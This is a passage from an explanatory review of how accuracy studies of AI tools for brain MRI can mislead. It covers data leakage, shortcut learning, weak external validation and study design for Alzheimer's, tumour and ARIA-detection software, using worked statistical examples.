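Wen and colleagues also produced the error on purpose. A network trained on shuffled slices scored 100% during development but 75% on patients whose data the team had withheld until peer review was over. The same kind of network, developed with a proper split, scored 79% during development and 76% on the withheld patients. The two networks did about equally well on these patients, but only the proper split gave a realistic estimate beforehand.

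A later review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025), sorted 44 studies by their risk of leakage and found the same pattern across the field.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Range of accuracy | Average accuracy | Studies with external validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (split by person) | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% | 5 |
| Moderate (unclear description) | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% | 2 |
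| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% | 0 |

The studies also differed in their tasks and used different data, from MRI to speech recordings, so leakage may not explain all of the 19-point difference between the top and bottom rows. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 67% in 2016–2019 to under 10% in 2022–2023. The 67% comes from only three studies, so the improvement is less certain than it sounds.

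Data leakage remains a risk in some areas of the field. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* lists earlier classifiers that sort MRI scans into four stages of Alzheimer's disease. All of them split their data by slice, and none reported a safeguard against leakage. According to *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, about 31% of the studies it reviewed cut scans into slices or smaller patches, and these studies seldom stated whether they had kept all of each person's images in the same data split. Without that information, a reader cannot interpret a very high accuracy.

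### How the public tumour images spread the problem

Much research on classifying brain tumours relies on two free image sets, hosted on the data-sharing sites Figshare and Kaggle. The Figshare set has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each, and labels every slice with a patient code. The Kaggle set merges these images with two other collections, SARTAJ and Br35H, but drops the patient codes, so researchers cannot split it by patient unless they trace the images back to their source. *SERA-Net*, a paper on a tumour classifier tested on a merged set of this kind, acknowledges this problem. It reports no exact duplicates, but notes that its check would miss a slice resaved at another size or compression level.

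Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how much patient overlap inflates accuracy on the Figshare images. They trained four networks twice, with the same number of images of each tumour type in every test group. Balanced accuracy was 92–95% when all of a patient's slices went into either training or testing, and 97–98% when they shuffled slices regardless of patient, a gain of three to five points for each network. Zahran and colleagues cite 96.7% for the best of ten networks on the same images, but consider it uncertain whether that comparison separated patients. The gain from overlap is much smaller than in the Alzheimer's experiments, probably because a tumour is often obvious on a single slice, so accuracy is already high without it.

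The Kaggle set also contains copies of the same image. Its curator released a second version in February 2026 and described it as free of duplicates. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) found that 79% of that version's 1,600 test images had a plain, mirrored or rotated copy in the training set. Of the 917 test images they traced to Figshare, all but two came from patients who also appeared in the training set.

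Researchers disagree about how much the copies inflate accuracy. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) removed 460 test images that had a near-identical copy in the training set, and the average score of nine networks rose by about one point. They concluded that the scores did not depend on duplicates. However, they traced only 201 test images to Figshare, while Duong and colleagues traced 917, and they describe no check for mirrored copies. Many of the test images they kept probably still had a copy, or another slice from the same patient, in the training set.

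Duong and colleagues had made a similar mistake. An earlier version of their study estimated that leakage changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. After the fuller check, they retrained the same models without any patient or duplicate image shared between the training and test sets, and accuracy fell by three to eight points. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, got a similar result for six models trained on a Kaggle collection. The models scored 94.5–95.6% on the whole test set but 90.3–91.7% on the 773 test images that had no duplicate or image from the same patient in the training set.

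Overlap between the sets can also make a test look independent when it isn't. Vangala and colleagues found that the Kaggle set contains 83% of the SARTAJ images. A team that trains on Kaggle and reports "external validation" on SARTAJ is mostly testing its classifier on images from its training data.

### Clear cases against healthy volunteers

In 25 of the 32 studies that Wen and colleagues reviewed, the classifier had to separate people with Alzheimer's dementia from people with normal cognition, a task few doctors need help with. Memory clinics see people with mild symptoms, depression, damaged blood vessels or another dementia, many of whom also have some brain shrinkage.

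A simplified example shows how much accuracy depends on the comparison group. Suppose a classifier measures only hippocampal volume and gives a positive result when it is more than one standard deviation below the healthy average. If people with Alzheimer's disease are on average two standard deviations below, with the same spread, the classifier flags 84% of them and clears 84% of healthy volunteers. Now suppose the comparison group is instead clinic patients with other conditions, whose hippocampal volumes are on average one standard deviation below normal, again with the same spread. Sensitivity is still 84%, but specificity drops to 50% and the AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.76.

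Wen and colleagues' networks separated Alzheimer's dementia from normal cognition with a balanced accuracy of 76–89%. For people with mild cognitive impairment, the clinically useful task is predicting who will go on to develop dementia. This was harder, and the networks' balanced accuracy fell to 69–74%.

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of control group comes from research on detecting Parkinson's disease from movement recorded by smartwatches. Zahran and colleagues report a study of 469 people in which balanced accuracy was 91% when the controls were healthy and 72% when they had conditions that doctors might confuse with Parkinson's. There is no reason to expect MRI tools to avoid a similar drop.

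In the Milan study of Quantib ND, Calloni and colleagues used a comparison group of people who had come to the clinic with memory complaints but turned out not to have dementia, instead of healthy volunteers. This probably helps to explain why specificity was only 74%. The study still excluded people with major strokes or other significant illnesses, and ten people who had no firm diagnosis or did not return for follow-up. A hospital's ordinary patients would probably be even harder to diagnose correctly.

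Studies with equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers also give a misleading predictive value. If a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half the people tested have the disease, 90% of its positive results are correct. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, only half of its positive results are correct.

### Shortcuts

A neural network uses whatever in the images best predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to the disease. If most of the patients come from one hospital and most of the healthy people from another, the network can learn to tell the hospitals apart. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Keeping each patient's scans in only the training set or only the test set does not prevent it, because both sets contain the same differences between hospitals.

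In the Kaggle tumour set, the tumour images come mostly from Figshare and the tumour-free images from Br35H. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple program on properties of the image files, such as size, dimensions and compression settings, but not on the images themselves. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. Eight standard neural networks given the images scored 96.5–98.9%. The networks were not given the file properties, but resizing and compression leave traces in the pixels that they could have used. A score in the high nineties on this set could therefore come from detecting tumours or from detecting which source an image came from.

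Duong and colleagues tested whether classifiers rely on the tumour itself or on other features of the image. They painted over each tumour with the typical brightness of the rest of the head and showed the altered images to classifiers trained on the originals. On average the classifiers still called only about 0–2% of these images tumour-free, much as before, and the accuracy of one typical classifier in naming the tumour type fell only from 86% to 83%. This evidence is limited because a uniform patch in the shape of a tumour is itself a visible sign of one. The patch also shows the tumour's position, which is medically informative because pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain. It is harder to explain away the finding that image size, proportions and colour format alone separated tumour from no tumour with 92% accuracy, when always answering "tumour" would score 75%.

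A shortcut is dangerous because it can disappear without warning when the data change. Vangala and colleagues ran their file-property program on a set of children's chest X-rays. It scored 99% on held-out parts of the training images but 50%, the same as guessing, on the official test images. A hospital that relied on the first score could install a tool that doesn't work on its own patients.

Alzheimer's classifiers can also rely on shortcuts. Brains shrink with age, so if the patients in a study are older than the healthy volunteers, a classifier can score well by estimating age. Researchers also often use software to remove the skull from the image, and if it trims a shrunken brain differently from a healthy one, the classifier can use the cut edge to predict the diagnosis. Of the 44 studies that Young and colleagues reviewed, 35 did not adjust for age, sex, scanner or any similar factor.

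### A different scanner or a different population

Even a classifier that has avoided all these problems may lose accuracy when the images or the patients change. MRI has no fixed brightness scale, so the same tissue can have different pixel values on two machines. Wen and colleagues found that a network did no better than guessing until they rescaled the brightness of every scan to a common range, after which it reached 80%. Rescaling does not remove differences in magnet strength, slice thickness or scan settings.

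External validation measures the combined effect by testing the finished tool on patients from hospitals that had no part in its development. Only 7 of the 44 studies that Young and colleagues reviewed did this. Wen and colleagues trained their networks on ADNI, a large North American research study, then tested them on other ADNI participants, on the Australian study AIBL and on OASIS. The table compares their Alzheimer's results, given as balanced accuracies, with those of two tests on tumour images.

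| Task | Same source as the training images | Another source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, network using the whole brain (Wen and colleagues) | 85% | 86% in AIBL, 68% in OASIS |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, network using the hippocampus (Wen and colleagues) | 89% | 84% in AIBL, 69% in OASIS |
| Which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop dementia (Wen and colleagues) | 73% | 50% in AIBL |
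| Three tumour types or no tumour, six models (Asare) | 90–92% | 78–95% in BDNeuro-MRI |
| Three tumour types, several classifiers (Duong and colleagues) | 81–88% | 36–39% in SARTAJ |

AIBL recruited and scanned people in much the same way as ADNI, and the networks that separated Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition did almost as well there. OASIS used different scan settings and a looser definition of Alzheimer's disease that included anyone with even slight impairment on a standard rating scale, so some of the drop comes from the change of reference standard. The 50% result for predicting dementia is no better than guessing, but it comes from only 33 people, who were considerably older than the ADNI participants.

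Accuracy does not always fall sharply on new data. Young and colleagues highlight a study by Klingenberg and colleagues that reached 82% accuracy with validation on four separate datasets, including OASIS. Young and colleagues consider 80–85% the credible range for current Alzheimer's classifiers, well below the figures that attract attention.

The tumour results vary more. The accuracy of Duong and colleagues' classifiers fell almost to the 33% expected from guessing among three types. Those classifiers used a network trained on everyday photographs and learned only the final step from MRI. When the researchers retrained the whole network on images from several sources, it correctly classified 94–95% of the Figshare tumours and 77–81% of the tumours from elsewhere. Wrong labels may explain part of the gap, because the Kaggle curator had replaced many SARTAJ gliomas after finding labelling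 problems. The images also differed in scan type and viewing angle. In Asare's test, by contrast, the best of six models scored 95.0% on outside images, after Asare removed every image that duplicated the training data.

In multiple sclerosis, the model based on vein signs, rim lesions and cortical lesions reached balanced accuracies of 97% and 93% on its two outside groups. It had to separate the disease from its mimics, which is closer to what neurologists face in practice than a comparison with healthy volunteers. Because its three features have a known biological meaning, it probably depends less on a particular scanner than a network that learns from raw pixels, provided the hospital runs a susceptibility scan. The study was retrospective, so nobody has yet shown that the model performs as well in routine use.

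### Do foundation models close the gap?

A foundation model learns general features from a very large collection of images, and developers then adapt it to a specific task with far fewer examples. Because the original images are so varied, the model might perform better at an unfamiliar hospital. Two of the six models in Asare's comparison were foundation models. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and MedSigLIP on medical images paired with text.

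On the Kaggle test images, the six models were statistically indistinguishable. On the outside images, MedSigLIP did worst, at 77.6%, while ViT-L/16, a standard network pretrained on ordinary photographs, reached 95.0%. This 17-point gap was not apparent in the internal test. Large-scale medical training therefore did not protect MedSigLIP against a change of source in this case. However, this was one task with one outside collection, and a different way of adapting MedSigLIP might have given a better result.

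Vangala and colleagues tested two models that match images to written descriptions, without training them further. CLIP, a general model, correctly classified about 94% of images in the Kaggle test set as tumour or no tumour, and BiomedCLIP, its biomedical counterpart, about 87%. A program that always answered "tumour" would score 75%. The medical model again did worse, but the tumour and no-tumour images in this set differ in so many ways that neither figure is strong evidence of how well the models would read a patient's scan.

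Developers have also built foundation models specifically for brain MRI, such as Prima and BrainIAC. Training on a large hospital archive could ease some of the problems above, since an archive includes scans from many scanners and many patients whom research studies would exclude. But a model whose labels come from radiologists' reports would still learn the radiologists' mistakes. Results from the hospitals that supplied the archive are also still internal, however many patients they cover, so any drop in accuracy at new hospitals can only be measured at a hospital outside the archive.

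General chatbots that accept images may also name tumours correctly because they saw the labelled scans in training. Their makers seldom publish what the models trained on, and the Figshare and Kaggle tumour images have been on the open web, with their labels, for years. MedSigLIP is the image-reading part of MedGemma, a family of models that take both images and text, but its score after retraining on tumour images does not show how well MedGemma would answer a doctor's question about a scan. A fair test of any of these chatbots needs scans that have never been public, from patients whose diagnoses rest on something other than the scan.

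## What does a sound accuracy study look like?

Leakage, shortcuts and easy comparison groups enter a study before anyone calculates its accuracy, so its designers have to deal with them in advance. Suppose a company has built a classifier for memory clinics that reads a structural MRI scan and reports whether Alzheimer's disease or something else explains the patient's memory loss. The results below are hypothetical, but the rules mostly follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, which lists 40 items to report in studies that test AI for diagnosis.

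### Choosing the patients

The company starts by stating the intended use. For example, the software might help neurologists decide whether to order an amyloid test for people aged 55 or over who come to a memory clinic with memory loss. The study then has to recruit those people. Volunteers from a research register would not be suitable, and neither would family doctors' patients, who are less likely to have Alzheimer's disease and tend to be at an earlier stage of it.

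The clinics enrol consecutive patients, meaning every eligible patient they see between two dates set in advance. Staff who choose from scans they already have tend to pick clear cases with complete records.

Specificity also depends on which conditions the people without Alzheimer's disease have. Suppose a classifier correctly rules out Alzheimer's in 137 of 152 such patients, a specificity of 90%. If 100 of them have depression, poor sleep or ordinary forgetfulness, and the classifier is right about 96 of those, it is right about only 41 of the 52 who have another brain disease, or 79%. A clinic that sees mainly the second group will get about twice as many false positives as it would at 90% specificity. The paper should therefore list the other diagnoses and how many patients had each.

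*Machine learning-based combination of the central vein sign, cortical lesions*, the multiple sclerosis study that Zahran and colleagues cite, also compared its models with an existing method. It tested 71 models against part of the McDonald criteria on the same patients, 204 with multiple sclerosis and 118 with conditions that mimic it, and 51 models did significantly better. The best of 71 models will look good partly by luck, so the results on the outside groups matter more than the top score. An Alzheimer's study needs a similar comparison, and the obvious choice is hippocampal volume adjusted for age, because clinics can already get it from software.

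### Locking the software and separating the hospitals

Before the first test patient arrives, the company freezes the software version, every step that prepares the images, and the cut-off. Otherwise it could find a sensitivity of 87%, lower the cut-off until sensitivity reached 90%, and publish that. The new cut-off would partly fit chance features of these patients. Researchers may still explore other cut-offs, but they should say which one they chose beforehand. A dated public protocol lets readers check this.

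The test hospitals must not have supplied any scans for training, which prevents the usual forms of data leakage. Data can also leak, less obviously, through software that makes images from different scanners look alike. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* warns that researchers must fit such adjustments without the test scans and then evaluate them at hospitals new to the software. If the company fits the adjustment to scans from the training and test hospitals together, the test scanners get a benefit that a new customer's scanner will not.

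The test hospitals should also differ from the training hospitals, because accuracy on scans very similar to the training scans, as AIBL's were for Wen and colleagues' networks, is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guide for models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome, asks authors to identify any differences between the training and test data in setting, eligibility, predictors and outcome.

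### Setting the diagnosis independently

Every patient has an amyloid PET scan or a spinal fluid test, whatever the software reports. Many old people have amyloid but lose their memory for another reason, so a panel of specialists weighs the result together with the history and memory tests and names the main cause. The panel does not see the software's answer or measurements, but it needs to know about strokes and tumours, so a separate radiologist can report only those. The staff who run the software do not know the diagnosis.

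*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of studies like this one, includes questions about blinding in both directions and about the time between the scan and the diagnosis, since the disease may progress in a long gap.

Amyloid tests cost money and some are unpleasant, so clinics may be tempted to test only the patients who seem likely to need it. That distorts both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 200 patients have the disease and 200 do not, and the classifier is correct for 90% of each group. It flags 180 people with the disease and 20 without. Doctors send everyone it flagged for the amyloid test, but only half of those it cleared. Among patients with a test result, the classifier has now flagged 180 of 190 people with the disease and cleared 90 of 110 without it. The study would report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 82%, when both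 are actually 90%.

### How many patients the study needs

A measured sensitivity comes with a margin of error, and the margin shrinks as the number of patients with the disease grows. The usual formula for that number is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin either way. The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 people with the disease.

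The same calculation for a specificity of 90% gives 138 people without the disease. If 60% of the clinic's patients have Alzheimer's disease, 230 patients would include enough people with it, but the study needs 346 to include enough without it. Allowing for dropouts, the company might enrol 420. By the same formula, the Milan study, which had 35 people without dementia, estimated specificity with a margin of error of more than 14 percentage points either way.

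These numbers are enough to estimate sensitivity but not to show that it exceeds a minimum. If a buyer wants the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 85% and the true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 138 diseased patients has only about a 50% chance of meeting that requirement. About 360 diseased patients would raise the chance to 80%. The formula also treats patients as independent, but patients at one hospital share a scanner and staff. A study of 420 patients from ten hospitals therefore gives a buyer more information than one of 420 patients from two.

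### Patients who drop out of the figures

Some scans will be too blurred for the software to process, and some patients will never get a reference diagnosis. Suppose 20 of the 420 patients have no reference diagnosis. The other 400 divide as follows.

| | Alzheimer's disease | Another cause | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool positive | 205 | 15 | 220 |
| Tool negative | 23 | 137 | 160 |
| No usable result | 12 | 8 | 20 |
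| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Leaving out the failed scans gives a sensitivity of 205/228, or 90%. Counting them as misses gives 205/240, or 85%. A paper should report both, since the first applies only when the software works and the second is what a clinic gets if nobody follows up a failure. Failures are seldom random, because confused patients find it hard to lie still in the scanner.

The 20 patients without a diagnosis add uncertainty. If all of them had Alzheimer's disease and the classifier had labeled every one negative, sensitivity on usable scans would be 205/248, or 83%. This is unlikely, but readers can calculate this lower bound only if the paper reports the patients without a diagnosis.

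Many papers leave such patients out. *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models*, a review of models that predict dementia in people with mild cognitive impairment, found that researchers frequently kept only patients with complete records, data that passed quality control, or follow-up visits. Many did not make clear how they handled people lost to follow-up.

### What a positive result means in different clinics

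In this study, 205 of the 220 positive results are right, a PPV of 93%. It would be lower where the disease is rarer. The general formula, with f for the share of people tested who have the disease, is

PPV = (sensitivity × f) / (sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f))

The table applies it to 1,000 people and a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| Share with the disease | True positives | False positives | PPV | NPV |
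| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 540 | 40 | 93% | 86% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99% |

When 5% of the people scanned have the disease, about two in three positive results are wrong, even though the software is the same. Real results would probably be worse, because more of the cases in such a group are early ones, which are harder to detect.

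Whether 45 true positives justify 95 false ones depends on how much harm a false positive does. Moons and colleagues include net benefit, which quantifies this trade-off, among the measures a study should report. If doctors would accept four false alarms to find one patient, each false alarm counts as a quarter of a true positive, and the net benefit per 1,000 people is 45 − 95/4, or about 21. If they would accept only one, it is 45 − 95 = −50, and the clinic would do better not to use the tool. Accepting four false alarms might be reasonable if the next step is an amyloid blood test, but not if it is starting a drug that can cause brain swelling.

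### Calibration

Many classifiers display their score as a probability. These probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often patients actually have the disease. For example, of 100 patients with a score near 80%, about 80 should have it. A good AUC does not guarantee calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the software halved every probability, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 90% chance of Alzheimer's would appear to have a 45% chance.

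To check calibration, researchers group patients by predicted probability and plot the share in each group who have the disease. Cao and colleagues also recommend reporting the intercept and slope of that plot. The intercept shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, which is common when a model has fitted its training data too closely. The Brier score, another option, is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A prediction of 80% gives a squared gap of 0.04 if the patient has the disease and 0.64 if not.

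Calibration can fail just because the disease is rarer in the new clinic. Developers often train on equal numbers of people with and without the disease, so the starting odds are 1 to 1 and a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In a clinic where 5% have the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 19. The same scan then gives odds of 9 to 19, which is a 32% chance, but the software still shows 90% unless the company recalibrates it. Moons and colleagues' questions include whether developers who corrected an imbalance in their data recalibrated the model afterwards, and whether the test used data without such a correction.

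### Scanning the same person twice

A study with only one scan per patient cannot show whether the software would give the same answer if the patient were scanned again. The company can test this by scanning some patients twice on the same day, letting them get up in between, and scanning others on two different machines. Agreement on the same machine is usually called repeatability, and agreement across machines or sites is called reproducibility.

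Suppose 60 patients have two scans each and the classifier gives conflicting results for six of them. One result in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so even without knowing the diagnoses, we can tell that at least six of the 120 results (5%) are errors. Most of these six patients will have scores close to the cut-off. The company could have the software report "uncertain" in that range, but the study must then state how it counted those results.

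A study of software that measures volume should establish how large a change must be before a doctor can believe it. If repeated measurements of the same hippocampus have a standard deviation of 2%, only a difference above about 5.5% (1.96 × √2 × 2%) between two measurements is unlikely to be noise. The software therefore could not reliably distinguish a 4% loss over a year from measurement error.

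### Age, sex, ethnicity and scanner

An overall sensitivity of 90% could be an average of 95% in one group and 70% in another. Collins and colleagues ask for results with confidence intervals in key subgroups, and Cao and colleagues want calibration and error rates for each group as well as the AUC. Age is an obvious concern for an Alzheimer's classifier, because Trudel and colleagues found a high rate of misdiagnosis in late-onset patients.

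Small subgroups give imprecise estimates. Suppose 20 of the study's patients with Alzheimer's disease belong to one ethnic minority and the classifier flags 18 of them. Its sensitivity in this group is 90%, the same as the overall figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the software might be missing nearly a third of such patients. With so few patients, the lack of a statistically significant difference between groups would not show that the software works equally well in each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the study would need about 200 people with the disease in each group.

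Comparing small subgroups also produces false alarms. If researchers make ten separate comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one difference will look significant even if the classifier works equally well for everyone. It is better to name a few important subgroups in advance, recruit extra patients from them, and publish the raw counts so that later studies can combine them.

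The reference diagnosis can also vary between groups. If people from one community decline spinal taps more often, the study will have fewer confirmed diagnoses for them, and perhaps only the clearest ones. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report whether they assessed the outcome the same way across sociodemographic groups.

### Reporting guides and appraisal tools

Four guides cover most of these points, and they do two different jobs.

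| Guide | Purpose | Examples of what it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting a test of diagnostic AI | Intended user, cut-offs fixed beforehand, unclear results |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting a prediction model | Reasons for the sample size, calibration, subgroups |
| CLAIM (revised 2024) | Reporting AI research on medical images | Scan settings, who labelled the test set, how far readers agreed |
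| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the quality of a study and its risk of bias | Leakage, blinding, missing data |

STARD-AI is the closest fit for the Alzheimer's study. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, consulted more than 240 people and added 18 new or modified items to a 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests of all kinds. The additions cover the datasets, the AI system and possible unfairness to particular groups. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, goes into more detail about images. Papers that follow it must report the level at which the training and test sets are separate, including whether the researchers split the data by patient or by slice (*Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*).

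A study can disclose its methods and still be unsound. Researchers who report that they split their data by slice have followed CLAIM on that point, but their accuracy figure is worthless. The TRIPOD+AI statement by Collins and colleagues says that it is not a tool for appraising quality and refers readers to PROBAST for that.

PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. Separating them is useful because a poorly built model can still get a fair test, which will show how poorly it performs. Reviewers also judge applicability, meaning whether the patients, inputs and diagnosis match the use they have in mind. A study of 60-year-olds at a research hospital could have a low risk of bias but still be of little help to a clinic whose patients are mostly over 80.

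### What the AI-RANO group recommends for brain tumours

Neuro-oncologists have their own guidance from the Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology (RANO) group, which writes the criteria that clinical trials use to judge whether a brain tumour is growing or shrinking. The ASCO Post's *Neuro-Oncology Guidelines Reveal How AI Could Improve Brain Cancer Diagnosis* explains that the motive for using AI is that individual radiologists measure tumours themselves and can interpret the same scan differently.

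Bakas, Vollmuth and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Response Assessment in Neuro Oncology (AI-RANO), part 2*, make recommendations on standardisation, validation and good clinical practice. They attribute AI's slow adoption in clinics to doubts about whether its results generalise and can be reproduced, and whether the methods work at scale. Much of their review concerns the stability of AI measurements, and it covers public datasets and software for checking that stability. King's College London describes the aims as more reliable clinical trials and safer care for patients.

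Stability matters because response assessment always compares one scan with another. Suppose a trial counts a 40% rise in tumour volume as progression. If repeated measurements of an unchanged tumour have a standard deviation of about 14%, roughly one comparison in forty will show that much growth by chance, and a patient could lose a drug that was working. A tumour study therefore needs repeat scans even more than the Alzheimer's study does. Its diagnostic labels should also come from tissue and genetic tests, and it should give the date of the classification the pathologists used.

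Researchers have been slow to adopt these conventions. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (2026) found that the studies it surveyed rarely reported whether their patients and outcomes conformed to AI-RANO or to RANO 2.0, the 2023 update of the general criteria.

### How well published studies comply

Recent brain imaging studies do better than older ones on some points. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers from 2025 on AI for conditions that neurosurgeons treat. Two-thirds used MRI and the rest CT. The reviewers rated the risk of data leakage as low in 93% of the papers, based only on what the papers reported. They found external validation in 76%, compared with 16% of the Alzheimer's studies that Young and colleagues reviewed.

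The 76% is probably too high for the field as a whole. Sulaimanov and colleagues searched for papers containing terms such as "external validation", "generalizability" or "data leakage", so they mostly found researchers who were already thinking about these problems. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* reviewed 264 studies, not limited to MRI, and found only 20 that tested a model on outside data. It rated 259 at high risk of bias and none at low risk. A missing external test counts towards a high rating, so the two findings overlap, but the reviewers also judged the sample too small in 162 studies.

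Even the better papers often omit calibration. Only 28 of the 91 studies Sulaimanov and colleagues examined reported it. *Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) radiomics in paediatric neuro-oncology*, a 2025 review of models for children's brain tumours, also found too little detail on calibration, and some of the studies it covered had no external validation.

None of the 91 papers fully complied with CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI, but the test was strict. The reviewers graded six broad areas instead of every item, and one incomplete area ruled out full compliance. One area was comparison with human experts, where it applied. Among the 26 papers on classification, the task closest to diagnosis, only one compared the model with specialists on the same data.

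## Do doctors diagnose better with the tool than without it?

Researchers measure a tool's effect on doctors' diagnoses with a reader study, in which doctors read the same scans with and without the tool. Comparing the tool with specialists shows only which is more accurate alone. In a hospital, a radiologist reads the scan with the tool's output on the screen, and may accept its mistakes or overrule its correct answers.

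### How a multi-reader, multi-case study works

Suppose a company wants to know whether its lesion-marking tool helps radiologists. It collects 200 scans, asks a panel of experts to settle the correct answer for each, and recruits 16 radiologists who were not on the panel. Each radiologist reads all 200 scans twice, once alone and once with the tool, and rates how severe the disease looks. In this design, called fully crossed, an unusually hard scan or weak reader affects the results both with and without the tool.

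Memory can still distort the result, since a radiologist who recognises a scan has an advantage the second time. Researchers therefore shuffle the scans and leave a gap of some weeks, called a washout, between sessions. Ideally, half the readers start with the tool and half without it, but some studies use one order for everybody. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, six radiologists worked out diagnoses from 500 written brain MRI reports, then repeated the task six weeks later with a language model's help. Anything they remembered would have made the model look more useful. *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* used the opposite order, with the tool first and a three-week gap, so that memory would more likely favour the unaided readings.

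The analysis has to allow for chance in the choice of scans and also in the choice of radiologists. If a tool raises sensitivity by 5 percentage points on average, the uncertainty in that figure is roughly

standard error = √(a²/R + b²/C + e²/(R × C))

where R is the number of readers and C the number of scans showing the disease. The benefit varies from one radiologist to another by a, and from one scan to another by b, and e is the remaining variation in single readings. With invented but reasonable values of 6, 20 and 60 points, the formula gives:

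| Readers | Scans showing the disease | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 200 | 5.4 points | −6 to +16 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4.4 points | −4 to +14 |
| 16 | 200 | 2.3 points | +0.5 to +9.5 |

Using ten times as many scans barely improves the estimate if only two doctors read them, because those two may be unusually responsive to the tool or unusually resistant to it. An analysis that treated the 3,200 pairs of readings in the last row as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points, which is far too small.

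A tool that only makes radiologists more suspicious raises their sensitivity but lowers their specificity, as a lower cut-off would. A good reader study therefore reports both, along with the AUC.

### Side effects of Alzheimer's drugs

The largest of the Alzheimer's experiments concerns ARIA, which anti-amyloid drugs can cause. Doctors separate ARIA-E (swelling or leaked fluid) from ARIA-H, which covers small bleeds (microhaemorrhages) and superficial siderosis, a film of iron that bleeding leaves on the brain's surface. They also grade severity. For example, a single patch of ARIA-E is mild if it is less than 5 centimetres long and severe if it is longer than 10 centimetres. Doctors use the grade to decide whether to continue, pause or stop the drug.

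Diana Sima and colleagues at Icometrix tested the company's own product, icobrain aria, in *Artificial Intelligence Assistive Software Tool for Automated Detection and Quantification* (2024). The software compares a patient's scan with an earlier one, colours in new and old abnormalities, and suggests a grade. Sixteen US radiologists read 199 pairs of scans with and without it, and three experts set the correct answers by consensus. Only two of the sixteen were neuroradiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves accuracy of brain MRI for amyloid abnormality monitoring*. The table comes from the summary that Icometrix wrote and the FDA published when it cleared the product in November 2024, and its figures for the radiologists are averages.

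| Finding | Measure | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the tool | Tool alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARIA-E | AUC | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| | Sensitivity | 71% | 87% | 94% |
| | Specificity | 92% | 83% | 67% |
| ARIA-H, either kind | AUC | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| | Sensitivity | 69% | 79% | 87% |
| | Specificity | 83% | 80% | 66% |
| Superficial siderosis only | AUC | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
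| | Sensitivity | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| | Specificity | 93% | 96% | 95% |

AUC for ARIA-E rose by 0.051 (confidence interval 0.020 to 0.083) in an analysis that allowed for variation among both readers and scans. This is good evidence that the tool helped these radiologists detect ARIA-E. The biggest improvement was in mild ARIA-E, which general radiologists are most likely to miss, where sensitivity rose from 47% to 70%.

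Specificity for ARIA-E and ARIA-H stayed above 80%, the result emphasised in the summary, but for ARIA-E it fell by almost nine points. Among the 123 patients with ARIA-E, the average radiologist found 106 with the tool and 87 without it. Among the 76 patients without ARIA-E, the average radiologist's false alarms rose from about 6 to 13 with the tool. The tool raised 25 false alarms in this group, so the radiologists dismissed at least half of them.

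That exchange looks generous because 62% of the patients had ARIA-E. The researchers included extra cases on purpose, and a clinic that scans every treated patient several times a year will see far fewer. If one scan in ten shows ARIA-E and the same accuracy holds, 1,000 scans would give these results:

| | ARIA-E found | ARIA-E missed | False alarms | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone | 71 | 29 | 75 | 49% |
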